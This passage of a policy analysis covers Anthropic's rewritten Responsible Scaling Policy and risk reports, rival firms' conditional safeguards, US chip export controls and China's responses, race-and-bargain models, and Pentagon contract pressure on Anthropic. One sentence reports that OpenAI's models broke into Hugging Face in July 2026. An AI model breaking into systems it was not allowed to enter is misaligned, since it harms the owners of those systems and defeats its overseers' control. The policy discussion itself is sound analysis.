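Anthropic also kept several procedural duties. It must keep an officer responsible for the policy, protect staff who report violations, and have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. It may not use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns. These duties are only partly binding, because the company's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

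Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them. The goals are not firm commitments, but they can be specific. One was to launch a set of security research projects. By April 2026 the company had launched them and replaced that goal with more detailed ones, according to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026).

### The new risk reports

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Unlike a system card, which covers one model, the report must include an estimate of the overall risk and an explanation of why the benefits justify it.

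If Anthropic admits that the risk from AI across the industry is high but argues that its own models add little to it, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The old escape clause would have let Anthropic use the same argument to lower its safeguards, with fewer procedural checks.

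Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the trust can also demand a review. But version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, narrowed access inside the company. Fully unredacted reports previously went to all staff with regular clearance, and now must reach at least 200 employees.

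### GovAI's criticisms and reasons for approval

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, first reacted badly to the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn public attention and might have prompted governments to act, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would do the same.

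They also feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might use the change as an excuse to drop their own promises without adding risk reports in return. This fear is a little more plausible given the experiment in which players copied opponents who had just taken a risk.

Critics also said Anthropic could still have committed to a minimum number of safety staff, or required its board to approve every model above a certain capability. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

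They argued in the policy's favour that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

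The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards. Removing that trigger makes an honest assessment easier, but it also gives the assessment fewer consequences. The value of the change therefore depends on whether anyone outside the company acts on the reports.

### What companies may relax if a rival is less careful

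OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements, subject to four conditions, if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, and its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. The company revised the framework again that September, mainly to cover more risks, such as harmful manipulation.

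| Policy | What triggers it | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None needed | Go ahead without meeting its industry-wide recommendations, unless it has a clear lead or all its relevant rivals are careful | Keep ASL-3 safeguards and explain the decision in a risk report |
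| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguard requirements | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of its own protocols | No detailed conditions |

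OpenAI's conditions are the most specific, but the least careful developer could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards of 4. OpenAI, or any other company with the same clause, could then drop to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. A law requiring at least 7 would prevent them from going below that level, but a careless release from abroad could still lead American companies to lower their safeguards to 7.

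Anthropic's current policy takes the opposite approach, starting with weaker commitments and strengthening them if competitors are careful. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to match its competitors' safety, delaying if necessary, if every competitor that has or is close to having a highly capable model can make a strong case that its model is safe.

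The second promise is hard to trigger because it requires all competitors to be careful enough. If each competitor independently had an 80% chance of qualifying, the chance that all of them did would be 51% with three competitors and 33% with five. An American law could make every US developer careful, but the promise still wouldn't apply if a Chinese company with weak safeguards were also close to a highly capable model. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

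Both promises also depend on how Anthropic defines "highly capable". In July 2026 it clarified that AI must speed up progress overall, not merely make it faster than it would have been without AI. If research would otherwise have slowed to half its former pace and AI tools brought it back to normal, Anthropic would not count that as crossing the threshold.

OpenAI's clause may change. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was revising its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

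### Which cause mattered most

Federal policy, commercial rivalry and how hard the companies' promises were to keep all changed between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, before the election and while Biden's order was still in force, so Trump dropping the rules cannot be the only reason companies made their safeguards conditional.

Anthropic's choice of which commitments to keep suggests that the difficulty of meeting them mattered a great deal. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had built at reasonable cost, and gave up promises it doubted it could keep. Those promises were also close to taking effect. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risk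 from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement.

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that week, but the rewrite did not concern the military uses they were disputing. The table lists what would help separate the three main causes.

| Main cause | What one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Federal policy | Companies restore their promises when Washington becomes stricter, and developers under stricter governments never weaken theirs | Washington restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, and the July policy did not restore the promise to pause, but a month is too short to judge |
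| Rivalry | Companies relax when rivals draw level and slow down when clearly ahead | Anthropic promises to slow down if clearly ahead, but only once it has a highly capable model or is about to |
| Difficulty | Companies drop costly promises and keep cheap ones under any government, then restore the costly ones if better technology makes them easier | Fits what Anthropic kept and dropped in February 2026 |

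The evidence for difficulty is inconclusive. By 2026, California and the EU required developers to publish safety frameworks, so companies had legal reasons to keep some of the less demanding practices. A better test would compare every version of the dozen or so company frameworks by date, strictness and home country. Dated internal drafts would help even more, because they would show whether a company decided on a change before or after the political climate shifted.

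Accidents can also change what companies do. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, at a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and Astra's hacking ability as signs of growing risk. No new federal safety statute had required the extra monitoring. However, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

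### Does dropping rules buy a lead?

The administration argued that safety rules slowed American companies and so helped China. When Trump replaced Biden's order, the White House called the old requirements needlessly burdensome and a threat to American technological leadership. In Paris the next month, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The companies made similar arguments. OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome.

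Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, does not dispute that AI raises security problems. He argues that the belief rests on three assumptions, and that all of them fail:

- Extra speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread within months, and that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
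- Rules slow innovation a great deal. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and that environmental standards for cars helped to create Tesla and BYD.
- A lead gained without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri replies that deregulation would leave it more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

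When every country reasons this way, each gives up its safeguards to gain an advantage, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The added problem is that the other countries soon cancel out that advantage.

The 13-month figure shows that a lead can shrink quickly, but not that deregulation fails to extend one, because Biden's order was in force for almost all of that period, from January 2024 to February 2025. A supporter of the administration could even blame the rules for the shrinking lead. The evidence on cars is also indirect. One review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, which is evidence against large benefits as well as large costs.

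Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much lead a company gains by dropping a safety rule. In the model, a follower closes about 13.3% of the gap each month by learning from the leader. If dropping the rule makes the leader 5% faster, the leader gains an extra 0.05 months of progress each month, but the follower also learns faster as the gap widens. The extra lead stops growing at about 0.38 months, or 11 days, when 13.3% of it equals 0.05 months.

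If dropping the rule made the leader 50% faster, the extra lead would approach 3.8 months. If capabilities didn't spread at all, even the 5% gain would add more than half a month to the lead every year. Abiri's conclusion therefore holds for light rules when capabilities spread quickly, while the administration's case is stronger against rules that would slow development substantially.

Executive Order 14110 required the largest developers to report on work they were mostly doing already, so revoking it can't have sped them up much. The administration's better argument was that the government could later use the test results it collected to decide which models a company may release.

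## Chip export controls and the response of Chinese developers

While the US government was dropping safety rules for American developers, it kept restricting the chips that Chinese developers could buy. Export controls slow Chinese developers by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, so they could lengthen an American lead without delaying American companies' research. A Chinese developer that cannot buy the best chips must either do less computing or link a larger number of weaker chips, which takes more electricity and engineering.

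*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) discusses most of the ways Chinese developers can respond to chip export controls, as well as the small output of Chinese chipmakers.

| Response | Example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the 2022 ban | The stock falls behind as new chips come out |
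| Buying chips designed to fit the rules | DeepSeek used a few thousand H800s, which Nvidia made for China | Washington can tighten the rules |
| Smuggling | Resellers pass on computers that contain restricted chips | Supply is unreliable, and sellers risk prosecution |
| Renting | A Chinese company uses restricted chips in a data centre abroad | The owner can cut off access |
| Making chips at home | Huawei's Ascend 910C | Chinese output was about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 |
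| Training more efficiently | DeepSeek rearranged its calculations to cope with the H800's slower connections | Rivals can copy the methods once they are public |

### What the rules measure

The first broad controls came in October 2022. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists their aims, which included cutting off China's access to high-end AI chips and stopping it from making its own. Regulators measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

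TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × length of each number in bits.

Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 990 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could sell China the H800, which was almost the same as the H100 but had slower connections.

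In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that gap. By January 2025, the strictest category covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. A second category covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, or with a TPP above 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the second category's limits of 2,400 and 3.2.

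| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above both limits | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits that covered the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need | China banned exports of three metals to the United States |
| January 2025 | A "diffusion" rule that sorted all countries into three tiers | The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply |
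| April 2025 | A halt to H20 sales | Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of stock |
| July 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 again | Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the much faster H200 to approved customers, for a 25% fee | China held up imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200, in place of near-automatic refusal | Officials approved hundreds of thousands of chips, but few reached China |

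ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) describes the diffusion rule. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* covers the H20 reversal, which took only three months.

The H200 decision had led to few exports by July 2026, despite large-scale approvals. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, who had wanted 3.4 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Every approval in the records was marked "Approved, not shipped". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia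 has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

China began admitting a limited number of H200 chips the next month under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. By November, Nvidia had reportedly stopped shipping the H200 to China.

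### How large a gap the rules leave

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest chip available in the United States at the end of 2025, Nvidia's B300, with the fastest that Nvidia could legally sell to China.

| Best chip China may buy | B300's advantage in processing performance | B300's advantage per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 23.6 times | 5.16 times |
| H200 | 3.54 times | 2.57 times |

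A buyer would need 2.36 million H20s to match the raw performance of 100,000 B300s, but only 354,000 H200s. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, they would equal about 250,000 B300s. In processing performance, the December 2025 decision undid three years of tightening. The B300 has 3.54 times the performance of the H200, and the gap would have been the same under the original 2022 rule, because the H800 matched the H100 and H200 on this measure.

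A fixed limit also becomes stricter as technology improves. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubles about every 17 months. If overall performance grew at that rate and the H200 remained the limit, the gap would grow to about sevenfold in 17 months.

These figures compare single chips, on the assumption that China complies with the export controls and has no better chips of its own. They are a poor guide to Chinese developers' total computing power, which depends on how many chips those developers buy, smuggle, rent and make.

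### Smuggled and rented chips

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said that Nvidia had complied with the law and that the diverted chips came from its "customers' customers' customer".

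The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, shows why exported chips are hard to trace. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia tried to inspect chips it had shipped to Megaspeed, many of which can sit in boxes for months before being installed. Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add more controls.

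Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that export controls do not prevent users in China from renting time on chips in another country, unless those users are under sanctions. Rented chips are less of a loss to the United States than smuggled ones, because the owner can see who the customer is and end the contract. They also do less for China's independence, which may be why Chinese companies have not relied on them alone.

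### Whether controls make the target more innovative

Critics argue that export controls push the target country to develop what it can no longer buy. The best causal evidence comes from a 2007 rule that restricted US exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The United States had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only products from the 18 dropped categories.

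Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. The affected firms then raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese companies that had supplied them with similar goods filed more than four times as many patents on the restricted technologies.

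The comparison is good but imperfect. Washington dropped the 18 categories because they mattered less to the military or because other countries also sold them, so they were not a random sample. Patents also measure effort better than ability, since a firm can patent many substitutes that are worse than the original. Controls can also reduce innovation. Chinese companies that had worked with American inventors patented less after Washington put them on its export blacklist.

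In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) examined whether the controls encouraged Chinese developers to build on open AI models. They counted "forks" on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are copies of a project that developers make to work on it themselves. The counts covered the five weeks before and after four US policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

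After these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers the study associates with China, and by 0.012 among those it associates with the United States. Chinese research papers also focused more on saving computing power, for example by compressing models.

Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and there are good reasons not to infer causation. They inferred a developer's country from the time of day, counting all activity up to 17:00 as Chinese. GitHub's records use Universal Time, so this would include the European working day and part of the American morning. DeepSeek also released its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 controls, which could have increased forks by itself. And China was promoting open-source software before the controls on advanced chips began.

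The same problem of timing applies to chipmaking. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* credits the controls with a major shift by Chinese buyers towards domestic chips, although the shift is clearest in older types of chip. But CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that replacing foreign chipmaking equipment was already official Chinese policy before the United States restricted sales to the telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018. In May 2024, China announced a $47.5 billion chipmaking fund, its third in a decade, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers more customers and more urgency, but China would have tried to replace American chips anyway.

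Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution, yet the technology still reached the United States and continental Europe. They also see little evidence that today's performance gap will last long. This is a serious objection to a policy meant to keep China behind permanently, but it matters less for one meant to gain two or three years while AI is changing quickly.

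### What the controls cost American suppliers

Controls could also weaken the leader by depriving its chipmakers of sales that pay for research. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to American companies when Washington put their Chinese customers on export control lists. It compares these suppliers with similar companies that exported to China but had no listed customers.

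The suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. They ended 50–75% more of those relationships than comparable companies did and began 60–68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers, probably because they feared a buyer would pass goods on to a listed company. They did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. Their share prices fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell.

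Chinese companies found new suppliers at home and bought more from foreign companies that U.S. export controls did not cover. For several years they increased their purchases of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, until the Netherlands restricted those sales under American pressure. An export control that one government imposes alone can therefore shift sales to companies in allied countries before it reduces what the rival can buy.

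CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reaches a more reassuring conclusion about research. It covers the 30 American and allied companies in a leading semiconductor stock index and uses their statements to investors to identify those affected by the controls. Affected companies spent 68% more on research and development in the two years after October 2022 than in the two years before, while the others spent 27% more. Both groups had raised their spending by about 30% after the 2019 restrictions on Huawei.

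The study attributes the 68% figure to a boom in demand for AI chips. The companies that lost Chinese sales in 2022 made chips for AI data centres, and demand for those chips surged everywhere else at the same time, which hid whatever the controls cost them. The sample also includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, so any that had shrunk and dropped out would be missing.

The two studies are consistent. Crosignani and colleagues cover many industries over more than a decade and also find no significant fall in capital spending. Controls seem to cost suppliers money without much reducing their investment, at least when other customers are eager to buy. A fall in AI spending would test whether this holds when demand is weaker.

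### When American satellites became munitions

Satellites are an example of export controls in an industry with stronger foreign competitors. In the mid-1990s, American satellite makers helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. Congress concluded that the advice could improve China's missiles, so it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's munitions list, which treats goods as weapons. The change took effect in March 1999.

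The munitions rules applied to parts as well as whole satellites, so a European satellite with one controlled American component needed the US government's permission to fly on a Chinese rocket. The government normally refused. The Franco-Italian manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space therefore built satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. The rules gave foreign companies a reason to avoid American suppliers even when they would have preferred American components.

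By commonly cited industry counts, American companies had more than 70% of the commercial satellite market in the mid-1990s and about half or less a decade later. The rule explains only part of that fall:

- Several satellite-phone companies, which had placed large orders with American manufacturers, went bankrupt around 2000.
- European manufacturers had merged into stronger companies with government support.
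- Customers ordered only about 20 large commercial satellites a year, so a few contracts could shift the shares a long way.

Thales built well under a dozen of the satellites it advertised as free of controlled parts. They made up at most 5% of the roughly 200 orders placed over a decade, far less than the share American manufacturers lost. The rule may have lost those manufacturers more sales through licensing delays and uncertainty, which affected customers everywhere, but that effect is hard to separate from the others. The clearest loss was in business connected with China, as Congress had intended.

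Avoiding American parts was also difficult. The State Department found that Thales's satellites contained controlled components. Aeroflex, the American company that supplied them, agreed to an $8 million penalty in 2013, and Thales dropped the satellite line. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list but kept the restrictions on China.

Nobody outside the reach of American controls can yet make the best AI chips in large numbers, whereas European companies could already build good satellites in 1999. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a forecast that Chinese chip output will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. American controls don't account for all the business Nvidia has lost in China, since the Chinese government has kept out chips that the US government was willing to let Nvidia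 sell.

### China's countermeasures

China controls much of the world's supply of several minerals that electronics manufacturers need. It has repeatedly restricted their export soon after new American measures.

| American measure | Chinese measure | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: wider chip controls | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite exports | 3 |
| 2 December 2024: controls on memory and chipmaking equipment | 3 December 2024: ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 |
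| 29 September 2025: export blacklists extended to subsidiaries of listed companies | 9 October 2025: much wider controls on rare earths | 10 |

China must have prepared these measures in advance, since a licensing system takes more than a day to write, but the dates strongly suggest that it timed them as replies. The 2025 exchange ended in a truce after the two presidents met that October. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year, and China suspended its October controls and the ban on the three metals for about as long.

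China limited purchases of American chips when Washington relaxed its rules. In July 2025, weeks after the United States allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. In September the regulator told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In 2026 China delayed imports of the H200 for months, then allowed them case by case.

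Beijing did not take every H200 it could get, even though Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the chip slightly more powerful than Huawei's best and Nvidia can produce it in far larger numbers. The Chinese government seems to have cared less about catching up quickly than about keeping customers for Chinese chipmakers and avoiding dependence on a supply that Washington had cut off and restored within three months. If so, the American reversals made the offer less attractive.

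Mineral controls have the same weakness as chip controls. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that China's 2010 cuts to its rare-earth export quotas led to new sources of supply and more innovation in industries worldwide that used rare earths.

### Less capability does not mean more cooperation

Export controls can reduce a rival's computing power and also make the rival less willing to accept limits on AI. These effects need separate evidence, and there is much more evidence for the first than for the second.

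The export controls clearly restricted which chips Chinese developers could buy and made computing power more expensive. Their effect on the capabilities of Chinese models is uncertain. The best Chinese models have stayed several months behind the best American ones as the controls were tightened and loosened, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

No study has measured how chip controls affect cooperation. The timing of the mineral controls suggests that each side treats the other's restrictions as hostile, as the security dilemma would predict. But the 2025 truce shows that governments can also trade restrictions away. The two countries set up a channel for AI incidents in autumn 2026 with chip controls still in place, so the controls do not rule out cooperation, though they may make it harder or narrower.

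Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that countries have the most to gain from a truce when they are evenly matched. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with half a mile left and a rival still at the start might choose to run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. Amodei had cited DeepSeek's progress as a reason for tighter chip controls. Goldstein and Salib draw the opposite conclusion and propose a joint US–China laboratory that would give both countries the most powerful AI at the same time.

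This argument explains the leader's incentives better than the follower's. If controls widen the gap, the leader has less to fear from racing and so less reason to make a deal, but the follower has more reason to accept one because it has less hope of winning.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out of the race

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary GovAI paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) model both sides of this problem. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get civilian technology in return. Stafford and Trager consider whether a country that leads in AI could offer its rival a similar bargain.

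Two countries do research that produces discoveries at random. Each discovery is useful by itself and might also be transformative AI, which would bring lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Research can also cause accidents that harm both countries. The leader may share some discoveries with the follower, which can use them without causing new accidents because the leader has already tested them.

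Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, they race from then on. If a discovery is worth 0.9 per period, the leader gets all 0.9 by keeping it to itself, while each country gets 0.45 if the leader shares it. The leader accepts the smaller payoff to be sure of reaching transformative AI first and to avoid the accidents the follower would have caused.

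Whether both accept depends on the size of the gap. In one of the paper's examples, where each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one, the outcomes are:

| Leader's advantage | Would the leader share? | Would the follower hold back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Yes | No, because it has a good chance of overtaking | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Bargain |
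| 3 or more | No, because it expects to win anyway | Yes | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the follower would keep researching however far behind it was, but not so valuable that the countries would race whatever the gap. If discoveries are worth less, a follower that is far enough behind gives up or accepts a bargain, and a bigger gap always helps prevent a race.

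Paying the follower to stay out of the race works less well than sharing discoveries with it. The leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead, so the follower, knowing this, would refuse the deal at the start. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The sharing agreement can also survive some cheating that neither side can see.

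Chip controls can therefore help or hurt the chances of a bargain. In this example, widening the gap from one discovery to two would make a bargain possible, but widening it from two to three would make it impossible. Nobody can convert discoveries into months, so the model cannot show whether widening the gap between the United States and China would help or hurt.

Stafford and Trager count a decision not to restrict exports as one way of sharing technology, but the H200 sales differed from the bargain they describe because the United States did not ask China to give up any kind of AI research. It asked for a 25% fee and required applicants to show that American customers would not face shortages, that buyers screened their own customers, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips. Chips are also poorly suited to such a bargain because the follower can use them for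 its own frontier research. Finished medical or scientific tools would be closer to the older, tested discoveries in the model.

### Buying time or fuelling the race

The safety argument for chip controls is that they let the leader slow down without losing its lead. Gan's catch-up formula provides a rough estimate of how much extra time the controls could give the leader against a follower that starts six months behind, assuming each halving of the follower's computing power slows its research by 29%.

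| Follower's computing power | Months to catch a leader that has stopped |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.1 |
| Halved | 14.2 |
| Cut to a quarter | 16.5 |

Even very effective chip controls add only a few months to the leader's lead here, because the follower learns most of what it needs from the leader. The controls would add more time if the follower relied more on its own research. Protecting models and methods from theft might therefore achieve as much as restricting chips, and doing both would work better than doing either alone.

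Any lead that export controls give American developers helps safety only if they use the extra time for safety work. The controls do not require these developers to test more or move more slowly, so a company racing against other American companies has little reason to do either. Without a domestic rule that applies to all of them, American companies may use a longer lead over China to develop faster.

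The argument that export controls fuel the race rests partly on the evidence about substitution. A country that expects further restrictions has good reason to build its own chip supply, and the more it succeeds, the less the next restriction can achieve. Controls may also have made open models, whose safeguards can be removed, more attractive to Chinese developers. Both changes could make a later agreement harder. Inspectors could count chips from a few known manufacturers more easily than chips from a separate Chinese industry or from smugglers, and no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

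Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that China wanted its own chips long before 2022. They can add that selling it better chips would help its developers move faster now, and that Beijing has already refused the dependence on foreign chips that such sales are meant to create. This reply is strongest if the most dangerous period will come within the next few years, before Chinese chipmakers can catch up. If that period is further away, the extra effort that the controls provoked has more time to succeed.

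Export controls would encourage cooperation more if the United States stated its conditions for lifting them. It could offer to relax a control in return for inspections or a limit on AI training, and restore it if China cheated. So far the United States has relaxed controls in return for a share of chip sales revenue or as part of a trade truce, which gives China no reason to expect a reward for restraint on AI.

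## Military contracts as pressure on a company's limits

Governments also influence AI developers by buying from them. If a developer limits how customers may use its model, a government can refuse to buy unless the developer drops the limits. This threat is much stronger when a rival is ready to sign a contract without the same limits.

Suppose a government offers a contract that would earn a developer $30 million in profit. After subtracting what it pays, the government values a model without limits at $100 million, a model with limits at $80 million, and no model at nothing. Two developers, X and Y, start with the same limits. Dropping the limits would cost either company $10 million, because staff would resign and its reputation would suffer.

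If X is the only company that can do the work, the government will accept its limits, because $80 million in value is better than nothing. X can therefore ignore the government's threat to walk away. But if Y offers a model without limits, the government would rather buy from Y, even if switching cost almost $20 million. X can then earn $20 million by dropping its limits or nothing by keeping them.

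If both developers keep their limits, the government again has to accept those limits. The table shows each developer's profit in millions of dollars, with X's first, assuming the government splits the contract whenever the two offer the same terms.

| | Y keeps its limits | Y drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **X keeps its limits** | 15, 15 | 0, 20 |
| **X drops its limits** | 20, 0 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer earns more by dropping its limits, whatever the other does, so both drop them and end up with $5 million instead of $15 million. Keeping the same limits protects them only if something prevents either from dropping its own. A law against the disputed uses would do that, because no developer could then win the contract by allowing them.

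A developer may also care enough about its limits to keep them without a law. If dropping them cost each company $20 million, both would keep them whatever the other did. But the government could change this by imposing a $10 million penalty on any developer that refused after its rival had signed, if giving in would cost that developer only $5 million. Each would then keep its limits only if it expected the other to do the same, as in the assurance game.

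### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made both kinds of threat against Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. It allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

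In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so other developers faced the same demand.

Claude was then the only model on the systems that the military uses for its most sensitive work. The Pentagon gained a possible replacement in February, when xAI agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, on classified systems for all lawful purposes, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

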